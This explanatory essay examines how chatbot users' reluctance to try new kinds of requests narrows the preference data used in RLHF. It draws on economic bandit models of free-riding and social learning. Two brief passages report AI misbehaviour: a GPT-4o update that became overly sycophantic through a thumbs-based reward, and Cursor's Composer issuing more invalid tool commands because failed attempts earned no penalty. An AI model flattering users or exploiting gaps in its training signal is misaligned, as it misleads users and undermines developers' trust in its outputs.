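# Under-exploration by AI users and its effect on preference data

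## How feedback from users becomes training data

Companies that run AI chatbots record how people react to the answers, and some train later models on those records. The records cover only what people ask for. For example, someone might use a chatbot every day to draft short emails because the drafts are good. She also has a lease to renegotiate, but she never asks the chatbot for a plan (which concessions to offer first, what to do if the landlord refuses), because she doesn't know whether the model writes good plans and a bad one would waste her time. As a result, she never finds out whether it plans well, and the developer learns that she likes the emails but gets no feedback from her on the model's planning.

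The user faces a small bandit problem, which is a repeated choice among options ("arms") of unknown quality where the chooser sees only the result of the arm she picks. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". Exploitation means choosing the option that looks best on current information. Exploration means choosing an option partly to learn from its result, at the risk of a worse result now.

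Suppose, using invented figures, that a user thinks the model has a one-in-five chance of being good at negotiation plans, and that a single trial would settle the question. A good plan would save her 60 minutes and a bad one would waste 20. Counting only the current task, the trial loses her 4 minutes on average (0.2 × 60 − 0.8 × 20), so a myopic user, meaning one who gives no weight to later learning, would not try it. But if she expects nine more negotiations, the trial also has a one-in-five chance of showing her that the model can save an hour on each. That adds 108 minutes on average (0.2 × 9 × 60), which makes trying the model the better choice.

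Even the longer calculation leaves out how her choice affects other people. If the plan turned out well, she might tell her colleagues. If she rated it, her rating might help train the next model, which strangers would use. Economists call this an experimentation externality, which is a cost or benefit to others of one person's trial of an uncertain option that the person does not count when choosing. People also learn about restaurants and farming methods by word of mouth, but the effect through the next model is specific to AI products. It depends on preference data, which are records of which of two or more model outputs a person preferred, or of signals such as ratings from which a developer infers a preference.

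### From a preference to a changed model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) breaks the standard method into three steps. The developer first trains a language model to follow requests. It then collects preference data and uses them to fit a second model, the reward model. This model takes a request and a response and outputs a single number that estimates how much people would like the response. Finally, the language model writes responses to many requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The method relies on people finding it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

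Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the outcome of paired comparisons. Give response A the reward r(A) and response B the reward r(B). The chance that a judge prefers A is then the logistic function of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose the reward model gives one negotiation plan a 2 and another a 1. The difference is 1, and the formula yields 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 judges in 100 would pick the first plan. Scores of 12 and 11 would yield the same prediction, since only the difference counts. In training, the penalty for each recorded comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the judge chose. The penalty is 0.31 if the judge picked the first plan and 1.31 if the judge picked the second, and the larger penalty shifts the scores further.

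Such a comparison provides information only about the responses shown. Lambert points out that the chosen response was better than the alternative, but both may have been wrong. The total penalty is an average over recorded comparisons, so a request that nobody made contributes nothing to it. The reward model can still score a negotiation plan, but it extrapolates that score from judgments about other things.

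Developers use requests again in the last step, when the language model trains by responding to them. They pay people to write requests for this purpose, and Lambert notes that these determine the range of topics the model trains on. Human preferences are only one source of feedback. Developers can check answers automatically for mathematics and code, and other AI models supply many of the preference judgments. Nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI preferences in the training of the latest models.

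### Where the preferences come from

Paid comparisons are the most expensive source. A developer hires a data company, the two agree on detailed instructions, and workers mark which of two responses they prefer. Workers often also record how strongly they prefer it, but developers commonly discard that rating and keep only the choice. Lambert describes a smaller contract, at about $500,000, as six weeks of work delivered in weekly batches. Because the developer writes the instructions, it can steer what the workers ask about.

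Explicit ratings by users, such as clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answer, are far cheaper. The user rates one response without comparing it to another, so the rating does not fit the Bradley-Terry formula directly, though some training algorithms accept such labels. OpenAI has used these ratings in training at least once. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o had added a reward signal based on thumbs data, and that this signal had probably helped make the model too eager to please. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because of this behavior.

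Some products show a user two answers to the same request and ask which is better. These choices have the same form as paid comparisons, but users are judging answers to their own requests. The image generator Midjourney offers several pictures for every request and trains on which one people select. Other companies may use such choices only to evaluate models. OpenAI lists them, along with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and patterns of use, among the things it measures when it tests a new version on a small group of users before release.

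The remaining source is users' ordinary behaviour, which doesn't require anyone to judge responses. When a person rephrases a request, complains about the answer or deletes code that a model has just written, that behaviour is evidence of the response's quality, and a developer can try to infer a preference from it. These signals are noisy but abundant, and until recently most developers had little idea how to use them.

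### Training on real conversations

Two research groups have shown that user feedback can be turned into training data, both with WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations between ChatGPT and its users. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, first had an AI model sort the users' messages. Opening requests made up 27% and new requests within a conversation 40%. In another 26.5%, users tried again and gave some feedback, such as a correction or a demand for more detail. Outright praise made up 1.25%, so most feedback in ordinary conversation is about answers that fell short.

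The group, based at Meta and Johns Hopkins University, used two methods to turn this material into training data for a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the first, the model rewrote an unsatisfactory answer to address the user's complaint, and the researchers paired the rewrite, as the preferred response, with the original. In the second, which did not require a complaint, they summarised each user's tastes from past conversations, had the model write 64 responses to a request, and used a reward model, given that summary, to pick the best and the worst.

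The models were tested on recent conversations from 100 users, which had been set aside for this purpose. Another AI model stood in for the user and judged whether each model's answer was better than ChatGPT's original one. The untrained Llama model won 32.5% of these comparisons. It won 52.0% after training on rewrites and 51.3% after training with the user-specific reward model. Ten human judges, each reviewing 50 exchanges, preferred these two trained models to the untrained one 72.6% and 74.0% of the time, respectively.

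Jin and colleagues also trained a version on the same requests with a generic reward model, which had no information about the individual user. It won 47.9%. So most of the second method's improvement required only the users' requests and a general notion of a good answer, without any information about how users had reacted. The study had no control group trained on invented requests, so it doesn't show how much using real requests helped. It does show that a request can be useful training material even when the person who made it gives no rating or further response.

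Variety among users also helped. With the same amount of data, conversations from 1,268 people produced a better model than conversations from ten heavy users. The requests in WildChat also scored 0.865 on a measure of how much they differed in meaning, where higher scores indicate greater variety, compared with 0.751 and 0.848 for two well-known sets of annotated preferences. Users as a group can evidently make a wide range of requests even if many of them, like the writer of emails, keep to a narrow range.

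One reason for caution is that the team replaced ChatGPT's answers with fresh ones from Llama before training, so the dataset pairs users' complaints with answers those users never saw. Another is that the gain depended heavily on filtering out poor rewrites. Without that step, the improvement in the user-based test fell from 23.4 points to 2.5.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, dispensed with preference pairs and reward models altogether. Their method starts from the observation that a model often gives a better answer once it has the user's next message in front of it. Suppose a user asks whether water is wet, demands a bare yes or no, gets a full sentence, and objects. The researchers take the original answer and compute the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) twice, once from the conversation up to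 that point and once with the objection added. The signal for each token is the logarithm of the ratio:

signal = log [ P(token, given the conversation and the user's next message) / P(token, given the conversation alone) ]

Here the superfluous words are less probable given the objection, so their signal is negative and training makes them rarer. If the next message is unrelated to the answer, each word's probability is nearly the same with or without it, and the model hardly changes.

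The training set came from a curated, feedback-rich subset of WildChat with about 20,000 conversations. Some 6,000 of these ended after a single answer and could not be used, which left 14,000 conversations and about 50,000 exchanges. Training on them required no one to label anything, and it modestly raised the scores of Qwen3-8B, an open model, on every benchmark Kleine Buening and colleagues tried. Its score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test of answer quality, from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following precise instructions, and from 13.7 to 16.2 on creative writing. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding requests. When the researchers replaced the curated conversations with a random sample of the same size, Qwen3-8B still improved on AlpacaEval, to 50.7, but did slightly worse on the hard requests.

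Both groups worked from old logs, whereas Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses live feedback. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor collects users' reactions to its coding model Composer, converts them into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it again, as often as every five hours. In controlled trials on users, edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor updates the model this often because feedback is most useful when it concerns the model being trained, rather than an earlier version that behaves differently. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool. Because those attempts never earned a bad score, Composer increasingly issued invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed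 this by putting the discarded examples back into the training data.

### What developers state about their own training

The large developers reserve the right to do something similar, though they differ in the permission they require. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on what individuals type into ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex unless they opt out. Even if they have opted out, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation when they rate an answer in it. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company trains on the chats and coding sessions of consumer Claude users who allow it. When a user gives a thumbs rating, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may use it in training. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says the company can use conversations for training while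 a setting called Keep Activity is on. Google also has human reviewers assess some of the chats and suggest better answers, so those judgments come from someone other than the user.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on business customers' data by default. Anthropic makes an exception for customers who send feedback or otherwise agree, according to its separate page for commercial products, also titled *Is my data used for model training?* If a lawyer discovers through her firm's account that a model negotiates well, her discovery will usually not affect the training data.

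The European Union now requires developers to disclose on a form whether they trained a model on user interactions, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. These forms are the best evidence of what companies have done, since privacy pages mostly describe what they may do. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), filed for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, confirms that the company trained the model on user interactions. It also lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the contents of the training corpus, but does not attribute those preferences to users or give quantities. Lambert, writing in November 2026, holds that professional workforces generate the datasets for the most popular models. The safest reading is that users' conversations and ratings do enter the training of leading models, as one source among several and in a proportion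 that the companies do not disclose.

### Who chooses the request and who chooses the response

Every item of user feedback depends on choices by both the user and the developer. The user decides what to ask, how to phrase it, and which model or feature to use. The developer decides how much the model's response varies, including how much randomness to allow, whether to generate one answer or many, and whether to show a second one for comparison.

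Exploration divides along the same line. Request-level exploration means trying new tasks, instructions, features or models, and it is mostly up to the user. Response-level exploration means producing varied answers to a given request, and it is mostly up to the developer. The division is not exact, since a user can press a button for another answer and a developer can suggest requests on the opening screen. Request-level exploration takes the user's time, while response-level exploration can be done with computing time alone. Jin and colleagues generated 64 responses to each request without involving any users, whereas the writer of emails who tries out a negotiation plan uses her own afternoon to do it.

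A developer can't make up for a request that users never make by varying the model's responses to other requests. For example, 64 drafts of an email won't include a plan for renegotiating a lease. Economic models of social learning describe people who bear the downside of trying an uncertain option while others share in what they learn. AI users are in this position when they choose what to ask for.

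## Free-riding on other people's experiments

When people can see how an untested option worked out for others, each has a reason to let someone else go first. Strategic free-riding means trying less because one expects to learn from other people's trials. The standard model is in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004). In one of its examples, a group of health authorities has an established drug and a new one that is either much better or close to useless. Each authority decides what fraction of its patients will get the new drug, and every authority sees all the results.

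### The model

N players face the same two-armed bandit problem. The safe arm yields s per unit of time. The risky arm is either good for everyone or bad for everyone. A bad arm yields nothing. A good arm yields lump sums at random times, at an average rate of λ, and these average g per unit of time, which is more than s. Players discount future payoffs at a rate r. The ratio μ = r/λ measures their impatience relative to how quickly a good arm can be identified.

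Everyone sees every choice and every payoff, so all players hold the same belief p, the probability that the risky arm is good. Only a good arm ever pays, so the first payoff (a "breakthrough") settles the matter. The belief jumps to 1 and everyone uses the risky arm from then on. Until that happens, the lack of a breakthrough is mildly bad news, and the belief falls according to

dp/dt = −Kλp(1 − p)

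Here K is the number of players using the risky arm at that moment, counting players who split their time between the arms as fractions. The equation is simpler in terms of the odds against the arm, (1 − p)/p, which grow at the rate Kλ. The belief therefore depends only on the total amount of trying so far. Ten players reach a given belief ten times as fast as one, but after the same number of failures.

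### When to give up

A myopic player compares s with gp, the risky arm's expected payoff right now, and gives up when the belief falls to s/g. A player who plans ahead continues for longer. At the point of giving up, a little more trying costs her s − gp per unit of time. It produces a breakthrough at the rate λp, and a breakthrough would raise her income from s to g for good, which is worth (g − s)/r today. She should stop when the cost equals the expected gain:

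s − gp = p(g − s)/μ

If N players cooperate to maximise their joint payoff, the gain counts N times, because one breakthrough raises everyone's income. Multiplying the right-hand side by N and solving for p gives the group's cut-off:

p*_N = μs / [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs]

If s = 1, g = 2 and μ = 1, the myopic cut-off is 1/2 and the formula reduces to 1/(N + 2). A single player should give up when her belief falls to 1/3, ten cooperating players at 1/12, and a thousand at 1/1002.

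Giving up earlier means abandoning more good arms. Suppose there are 200 new drugs, 100 good and 100 bad, so the starting belief that any one of them is good is 1/2. The players test each drug until it has a breakthrough or the belief falls to their cut-off. Bad drugs never have a breakthrough, so the players eventually abandon all 100. If the cut-off is 1/3, a third of the abandoned drugs must be good, so the players abandon 50 of the 100 good drugs along with the bad ones. If the cut-off is 1/12, they abandon only about nine of the good drugs, or one in 11.

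In general, the chance of abandoning a good arm equals the odds against it at the start divided by the odds against it at the end. Here the odds start at 1 in both cases. They end at 2 for the lone player and at 11 for the ten who cooperate. The amount of trying grows with the logarithm of the ratio of final to starting odds, so the ten do about three and a half times as much trying in total as the lone player, or about a third as much each.

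### Why a group stops where one person would

Now suppose each player cares only about her own payoff. In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing her strategy while the others keep theirs. Keller and colleagues study strategies that depend only on the current belief, and prove that there is exactly one equilibrium of this kind in which all players use the same strategy. In the example, players in this equilibrium stop trying when the belief reaches 1/3, whether there are two players or a thousand.

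Players who don't cooperate stop trying a drug at the same point as a lone player, when they believe the chance that it is good has fallen to 1/3. The last players still trying bear the full loss from their own trials. They expect no further trials by anyone unless there is a breakthrough, and after a breakthrough they would already know all they need to know. They therefore face the same decision as a lone player. The group can't stop sooner either, because at any belief above 1/3 a player would find it worthwhile to try even if nobody else did. As a result, ten players abandon half of the good drugs, when they would abandon only one in 11 by cooperating.

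They also learn slowly. At a belief of 0.4, a lone player would use the risky arm all the time. The formula for the symmetric equilibrium implies that two players at that belief give it a combined 27% of one person's time, and ten players give it only 15%. Adding players reduces the total because each has more people whose results they can wait for. This total falls further as the belief approaches 1/3.

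Players can do somewhat better by taking turns. Keller and colleagues construct equilibria in which one player tries while another free-rides, and then they swap. The more evenly they share the trying, the faster the group learns. If they swap a finite number of times, someone has to go last, and that player stops at the same cut-off as a player alone would. If they swap endlessly, trying less and less each turn, nobody goes last and the group can do almost as much trying as it should, though still too slowly.

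### Encouragement and punishment

In an earlier model, Bolton and Harris (1999, *Strategic Experimentation*) showed that an incentive called the encouragement effect works against free-riding. A player may try more now because she expects others to try later. The risky arm's payoff fluctuates continuously in their model, so good and bad news arrives in small pieces. A player whose trial goes fairly well makes the others a little more hopeful, so they try more and she learns from their results. This can make it worthwhile for her to continue at beliefs where a lone player would have stopped.

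The encouragement effect arises only if her trial makes others more likely to try and their trials are still useful to her. The second condition fails in the model of Keller and colleagues, where the only good news is a breakthrough that proves the arm is good, so she has nothing left to learn from later trials. Keller and Rady, in *Strategic Experimentation with Poisson Bandits*, let a bad arm pay out too, but less often than a good one, so a success is not conclusive. They found the effect in every equilibrium in which strategies depend on the current belief.

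That restriction on strategies matters a great deal, because players who respond only to the current belief cannot punish anyone for shirking. In *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, Hörner, Klein and Rady (2020) let players respond to past conduct as well, so they can threaten to stop experimenting for good as soon as one of them shirks. A player who is tempted to shirk then knows that her choice decides whether the whole group continues, which gives her the same reasons to go on as the group has. Hörner and colleagues proved that fully efficient equilibria exist when payoffs fluctuate as in Bolton and Harris's model, provided that players can revise their choices at short enough intervals.

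The threat of punishment is weaker when breakthroughs are conclusive, because after a breakthrough everyone wants the risky arm, including the players who are supposed to punish the shirker by avoiding it. In the best equilibrium for this case, all players try the risky arm at full speed until the belief reaches the lone player's cut-off, and then stop. Punishment prevents the delay, but players still stop too early. The table shows the payoffs in the example when the starting belief is 1/2. They are averages per player, on a scale where using only the safe arm yields 1 and knowing the truth from the outset would yield 1.5.

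| Arrangement | Belief at which trying stops | Chance of abandoning a good arm | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player alone | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1.125 |
| Ten players, symmetric equilibrium without punishment | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1.153 |
| Ten players, best equilibrium with punishment | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1.233 |
| Ten players cooperating | 1/12 | 1/11 | 1.358 |
| A thousand players cooperating | 1/1002 | 1/1001 | 1.496 |

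Without punishment, ten players get only about an eighth of what they could gain by cooperating instead of each working alone.

Ten people would also get a payoff of 1.233 if they pooled their results but each planned as though nobody else would ever try anything. This is 0.125 less than they would get by cooperating, because each ignores how her experiments benefit the others. Waiting for others to go first lowers the payoff by a further 0.08, to 1.153. Economists often call the whole shortfall free-riding, but its two parts arise under different conditions. People wait only if they expect to see someone else's results, whereas they can ignore a benefit to strangers without knowing that the strangers exist.

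### When results are private

So far every player has seen every result. Hiding the results makes free-riding harder, although each trial then teaches fewer people. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, by Heidhues, Rady and Strack, analyses a version in which time moves in steps. When results are public, the players stop experimenting at the point where a lone player would, even if a mediator helps them coordinate. When results are private, they can sometimes achieve the socially best pattern of experimentation, provided that success on any one trial is not too likely. The players can talk to each other at any time, and one who has had a success has no reason to lie about it. How long they wait to share their results matters, because a player who hasn't yet heard the others' news has more reason to run trials of her own.

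*Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2026) studies players who can't communicate. Two players take turns, and each sees which arm the other picks but not the payoff. If Ann keeps choosing the risky arm, Bob can't tell whether she has had a success or is still looking for one. He is therefore more hopeful than if he had seen her failures, and he tries for longer. Ann can learn from his later choices, because he will stay with the risky arm if he succeeds. So even after her own trials have failed, she has a reason to continue, to keep him trying.

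Renault and colleagues proved that when results are private, the players make at least as many trials in every equilibrium as they would with public results. They obtained a sharper result for equilibria in which nobody randomises and players draw sensible conclusions from unexpected moves. If the pair would do best to give up after 20 failures in total, and the starting belief is above the lone player's cut-off, they give up after between 18 and 40 failures in any such equilibrium. Private results can thus remove under-exploration and even lead to too many trials. However, for some starting beliefs, no equilibrium of this kind exists when the players are very patient, unless a good arm succeeds on almost every trial. The mechanism also requires each player to watch what the other chooses.

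### Free-riding in the laboratory

Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, tested the model of Keller and colleagues on 100 people in Sydney, who played in groups of two or three. The safe arm paid 10 points a second. The risky arm was good with probability 1/2, and a good one paid 2,500 points about once every 100 seconds, or 25 points a second on average. Each participant played six games, which ended at random times and lasted two minutes on average. With these numbers, a lone player should give up on the risky arm when the believed probability that it is good falls to 0.23, a cooperating pair at 0.10 and a cooperating trio at 0.05.

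Everyone could see their partners' choices and payoffs on the screen. In the strategic treatment, all members of a group had the same kind of risky arm, so they could learn about their own arm from a partner's results. In the control treatment, chance decided separately for each member whether the arm was good, so they could not. Eye-tracking confirmed that people understood the difference. Members of pairs directed 39% of their glances at their partner's payoffs when these were informative and 14% when they were not.

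Participants tried the risky arm less when they could learn from others. People who pool their failures become pessimistic sooner, so this alone would not show free-riding. Hoelzemann and Klein therefore compared behaviour at the same beliefs, in a range just above the lone player's cut-off. In this range, at least one player free-rides in the equilibria of Keller and colleagues. Pairs used the risky arm 51% of the time in the strategic treatment and 78% in the control treatment, and the figures for trios were almost the same. People also seemed to take turns. Before the first breakthrough, exactly one member of a pair was using the risky arm 63% of the time, compared with 20% in the control treatment, and participants switched arms about four times as often. Groups that played the best equilibrium with punishment would have shown neither free-riding nor turn-taking.

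Free-riding does not explain all of this. When players are more optimistic about the risky arm, it is the better choice whatever their partners do, so they have no strategic reason to avoid it. Yet pairs used it only 68% of the time in the strategic treatment, compared with 90% in the control treatment. This gap of 22 percentage points was smaller than the 27-point gap at beliefs where the theory predicts free-riding. The difference was statistically significant for pairs, but trios showed no such difference. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that people meant to free-ride and misjudged when to begin. A general tendency to relax when others are working on the same problem would fit the figures about as well.

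The theory was less accurate about when people would stop experimenting. In the two games where beliefs fell below the lone player's cut-off, it predicts that everyone will use the safe arm. Members of groups in the strategic treatment still used the risky arm between 33% and 51% of the time, and those in the control treatment between 66% and 76%. People evidently free-rode to some extent, but they did not stop experimenting as early as the model predicts.

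A simpler experiment separates free-riding from a failure to value information. Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2009), in *Be My Guinea Pig*, paired up 52 students for 20 rounds of two periods each. In each period, a player could take a fixed sum or draw three times from an urn with an unknown share of red balls, earning $5 for each red one. If every share is equally likely, the three draws are worth $7.50 on average. Both players saw the results of the first period before they chose again.

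The best choice for players whose fixed sum was $8 depended on their partner. Drawing in the first period cost them 50 cents on average, but the information raised their expected second-period payoff by $1.25, because they could go back to the urn if it looked good. If their partner's fixed sum was $12, the partner had no reason to draw, so the $8 players should have drawn themselves. If their partner's fixed sum was $4, the partner should have drawn in any case. The $8 players should then have taken their fixed sum and watched, because three draws of their own would have added only about 14 cents' worth of information to the partner's three.

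The $8 players drew 47% of the time with a $12 partner and 22% of the time with a $4 partner. They free-rode strategically, drawing less when they could expect to learn from their partner. But theory predicts that they always draw with a $12 partner, and more than half the time they did not, although they had nobody to free-ride on. In this experiment, the failure to value information was a larger problem than free-riding, though it cost only about 75 cents on average. The published version, *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab* (Boyce, Bruner and McKee, 2016), confirmed a significant strategic effect and attributed the shortage of draws to decision errors and somewhat pessimistic expectations about the urn, rather than to dislike of risk. Hoelzemann and Klein cite a test of the single-player version of the model in which people also explored less than they should have.

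Teams that share the reward behave differently. In *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation*, Brütt (2025) had 384 students play 30 rounds in changing pairs. In each of two stages, a player chose what percentage of a small budget to invest in a project that was good with probability 1/2. The more the pair invested in a good project, the more likely it was to succeed, and a success paid €13 to both partners. Theory predicts little investment in the first stage, especially if partners can see each other's choices. A large investment that fails makes one's partner pessimistic, so each player should hold back to keep the other hopeful.

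In Brütt's experiment, students working on a joint project invested 71% in the first stage when their partner could see the amount and 61% when the partner could not. The predictions were 10% and 34%, and the efficient level was 100%. Investment was lower, at 57% and 50%, in a version where partners had separate projects and could not learn from each other, though a success still paid both. Students in this experiment therefore invested more when they could learn from a partner, which is the opposite of what free-riding would produce.

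The students knew they might discourage their partners. When visible investments failed, they became more pessimistic and expected their partners to do the same. Brütt's explanation is that people lead by example and that groups develop a norm of investing a lot. Investments varied less within groups whose members could see each other's choices, and people invested more after seeing earlier partners do so. However, she did not measure norms directly, and they can't easily explain why students invested nearly twice the predicted amount when their choices were hidden. Short-sightedness may be part of the reason, because the project's immediate payoff was high enough that a player who cared only about the first stage would have invested 81%. Short-sightedness would therefore lead people to try more here, although it leads them to try too little when a trial costs more than it is likely to return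 immediately, as it did for the $8 players at the urn.

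## How learning fails when each person chooses only for themselves

A free-rider avoids trying new options because she expects to learn from somebody else's trial. Many people who pick a restaurant or a software feature probably have no such plan. They look at the reviews, choose whatever seems best for the occasion, and don't think about what anyone will learn from their choice. A population of such myopic users can end in a learning failure, where it settles on the worse of two options and stops trying the better one. This can happen even if everyone reports every result and interprets the evidence correctly.

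### Stuck after two trials

Suppose one arm succeeds 70% of the time and another 50%, and nobody knows these rates. Someone tries each arm once and publishes the results. Visitors then arrive one at a time, look at all the results so far, and pick the arm with the higher average.

With probability 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, the better arm fails on its only trial and the worse arm succeeds. The averages are then 0 and 1, so the first visitor picks the worse arm, and so does everyone after her. The worse arm's average drifts down towards 0.5, but it can never reach 0 because it already has one success. The better arm's average stays at 0 because nobody tries it again.

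The same thing can happen if both arms fail at first. When visitors break ties with a coin toss, the worse arm succeeds first in 5 out of 12 such cases, and the better arm then stays at 0. This adds 6 percentage points, so the total chance of a learning failure is at least 21%.

Theorists measure the damage as regret, the shortfall from what people would have got by always using the better arm. In the 15% of cases above, each visitor loses 0.2 successes on average. Averaged over all cases, that is 0.03 successes per visitor, or 30 for a thousand visitors and 30,000 for a million. Regret that grows in proportion to the number of visitors is called linear, and it means that early bad luck keeps reducing later visitors' successes, however many visitors there are. An algorithm that chose for everyone could occasionally return to the neglected arm, and its regret would grow only with the logarithm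 of the number of visitors.

Each visitor in this example would pick the same arm even if she knew that nobody would come after her, so she is not free-riding. If all success rates seemed equally likely at the start, one failure lowers the estimate for an arm to 1/3 and one success raises it to 2/3. Trying the better arm would therefore lower her estimated chance of success from 2/3 to 1/3. Learning fails because only later visitors would gain from what she learned, and she does not count their benefit when she chooses.

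### Why this is not herding

The result looks like herding, in which people copy each other's choices, but it has a different cause and needs a different remedy. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys herding models. In the simplest one, people decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each person has a private hint that is right more than half the time, and can see what earlier people chose, but not their hints.

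Ann goes first and follows her hint. Bob can work out Ann's hint from her choice. If his own hint agrees, he does the same as Ann, and if it disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose Carol sees that both of them adopted. Ann's hint was certainly favourable and Bob's probably was, so together they outweigh Carol's even if hers is unfavourable. She adopts whatever her hint is, so the next person learns nothing new from her choice. He and everyone after him are in the same position as Carol, so they adopt too, in what is called an information cascade.

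If Ann and Bob make different choices, their hints cancel and Carol has only her own hint to go on, as Ann did. With hints that are right 70% of the time, these rules imply that the crowd ends up in the wrong cascade about 25% of the time. Ann is wrong 30% of the time using only her own hint, so the crowd does only slightly better than she does, even with thousands more hints.

If everyone could see the hints as well as the choices, the evidence would keep growing and, as Bikhchandani and colleagues explain, people would eventually settle on the right choice. Publishing what people know therefore solves the herding problem, in which each person receives a hint whatever she chooses but others can't see it. It wouldn't help the visitors choosing between the two arms, because they can already see everything. In a bandit problem, people get new information about an arm only when somebody uses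 it.

### More trials, more caution, more hope

The 15% figure comes from a single unlucky trial. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, worked out how much each of three changes helps: more initial trials, visitors who are more cautious about limited evidence, and visitors who are more hopeful about it.

In their model each of two arms starts with N₀ trials. Visitors arrive one at a time, see the full record, use one arm once and leave. They need not go by plain averages. A visitor may value an arm at any number in a band around its average:

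average ± √(η/n)

Here n is the number of times people have used the arm so far, and η (eta) sets how far a visitor's judgment can stray from the data. If η is 0, she goes by the average. An optimist uses the top of the band and a pessimist the bottom. Visitors can differ from one another, choose partly at random or give more weight to recent results, as long as they stay within the band.

Let Δ be the gap between the two success rates. If neither rate is too close to 0 or 1, and N₀ is large enough relative to η, the probability that no visitor ever uses the better arm is, up to a constant factor, at least

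√((1 + η)/N₀) × e^(−c(η + N₀Δ²))

where c is another positive constant. When the arms are hard to tell apart from the initial trials, N₀Δ² is small and the exponential part depends only on η. The theorem's main message is that the chance of failure falls no faster than exponentially in η, and does not fall at all as more visitors arrive. Regret is therefore linear.

More initial trials help slowly. For visitors who go by averages, quadrupling N₀ halves the guaranteed minimum chance of failure, as long as the arms remain hard to tell apart. The term N₀Δ² starts to matter when N₀ is around 1/Δ², which is 25 trials for a gap of 20 percentage points and 2,500 for a gap of two points. Failure also doesn't require luck as bad as in the opening example. With ten initial trials, an arm that works 70% of the time would fail all ten only about six times in a million.

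The proof combines two milder pieces of luck. The better arm's initial average comes out somewhat too low, and the worse arm's running average never drops below a slightly higher level. The second has to hold forever, but it only requires good early results, because a running average settles down as results accumulate. The better arm's average stays too low because nobody tries that arm again.

Pessimism doesn't help, because the band is wider for an arm with fewer trials. Take η = 0.25, and suppose a neglected arm has succeeded in 14 of 25 trials (56%) while a popular one has succeeded in half of 2,500. The band extends 10 percentage points either side of the average for the neglected arm and one point for the popular arm. A pessimist values the neglected arm at 46% and the popular one at 49%, so she picks the popular arm despite its worse record. An optimist values them at 66% and 51% and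 tries the neglected one. Banihashem and colleagues proved that the minimum chance of failure they established for people who go by averages also applies to any mixture of pessimists.

Even a small fraction of optimists helps. If every visitor is an optimist with the same η, the bound on regret has two terms. One is proportional to the number of visitors but shrinks exponentially as η rises. The other is the fixed amount of regret from finding out which arm is better. If only a fraction q of visitors are optimists, and they arrive at random among others who judge as they like within their own band, the bound has the same form, except that the fixed term is divided by q. With 1% optimists instead of 10%, that term is ten times as large, but it still doesn't grow with the number of visitors. The optimists use the better arm until its record convinces everyone else to switch to it.

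These optimists try the neglected arm because they overrate it, not because they are more public-spirited than anyone else. Moderate optimism still leaves some chance of permanent failure. To remove it, η would have to grow with the logarithm of the number of visitors. In simulations with success rates of 55% and 45%, and of 51% and 49%, failures were substantial and became worse as visitors became less optimistic.

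Another theorem in the same paper covers an option that nobody has tried. Suppose everyone starts with the same, correct beliefs, and expects a familiar option to succeed 60% of the time and a new one 50%. Then the probability that nobody ever tries the new option is at least the difference, 10%.

Let D be the amount by which people currently expect the familiar arm to beat the new one, starting at 0.1. Correct beliefs move with the evidence but don't drift on average, so if we record D when somebody first tries the new arm, or at the end if nobody does, its average is still 0.1. At a first trial D must be zero or less, since otherwise the visitor would have chosen the familiar arm. If there is no trial, D can be at most 1. The average can therefore reach 0.1 only if nobody tries the new arm in at least 10% of cases. In some of those cases the new arm may be worse, and people are right to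 ignore it. But if the new arm has some chance of being excellent whatever the familiar arm is like, other cases are learning failures, and regret is again linear.

### Users who make several attempts

People often use a chatbot several times for one purpose. Someone who wants help with a CV can try a few prompts and keep the best result. She has a selfish reason to explore, because what she learns from her first attempt can improve the second. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) give as one motivation for their model people who prompt an AI repeatedly and share what works through the platform or social media. They ask whether many small bursts of exploration add up to enough exploration overall.

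Users who choose only for themselves sometimes explore enough for others to learn which option is better. Suppose each of two options always gives the same result, and each user makes two choices and keeps the better result. The first user tries both options because that is best for her, and everyone after her knows which to use.

In the general model, each user makes m choices in a row, called an episode. In each round she can use one of two arms, which succeed at fixed but unknown rates, or skip the round. Using an arm subtracts a small amount from her reward to represent her time and effort. She sees all earlier users' results and plans her episode optimally, but she gives no weight to later users. A person who comes back later counts as a new user, on the assumption that people explore within a burst of activity but are mostly short-sighted over longer periods.

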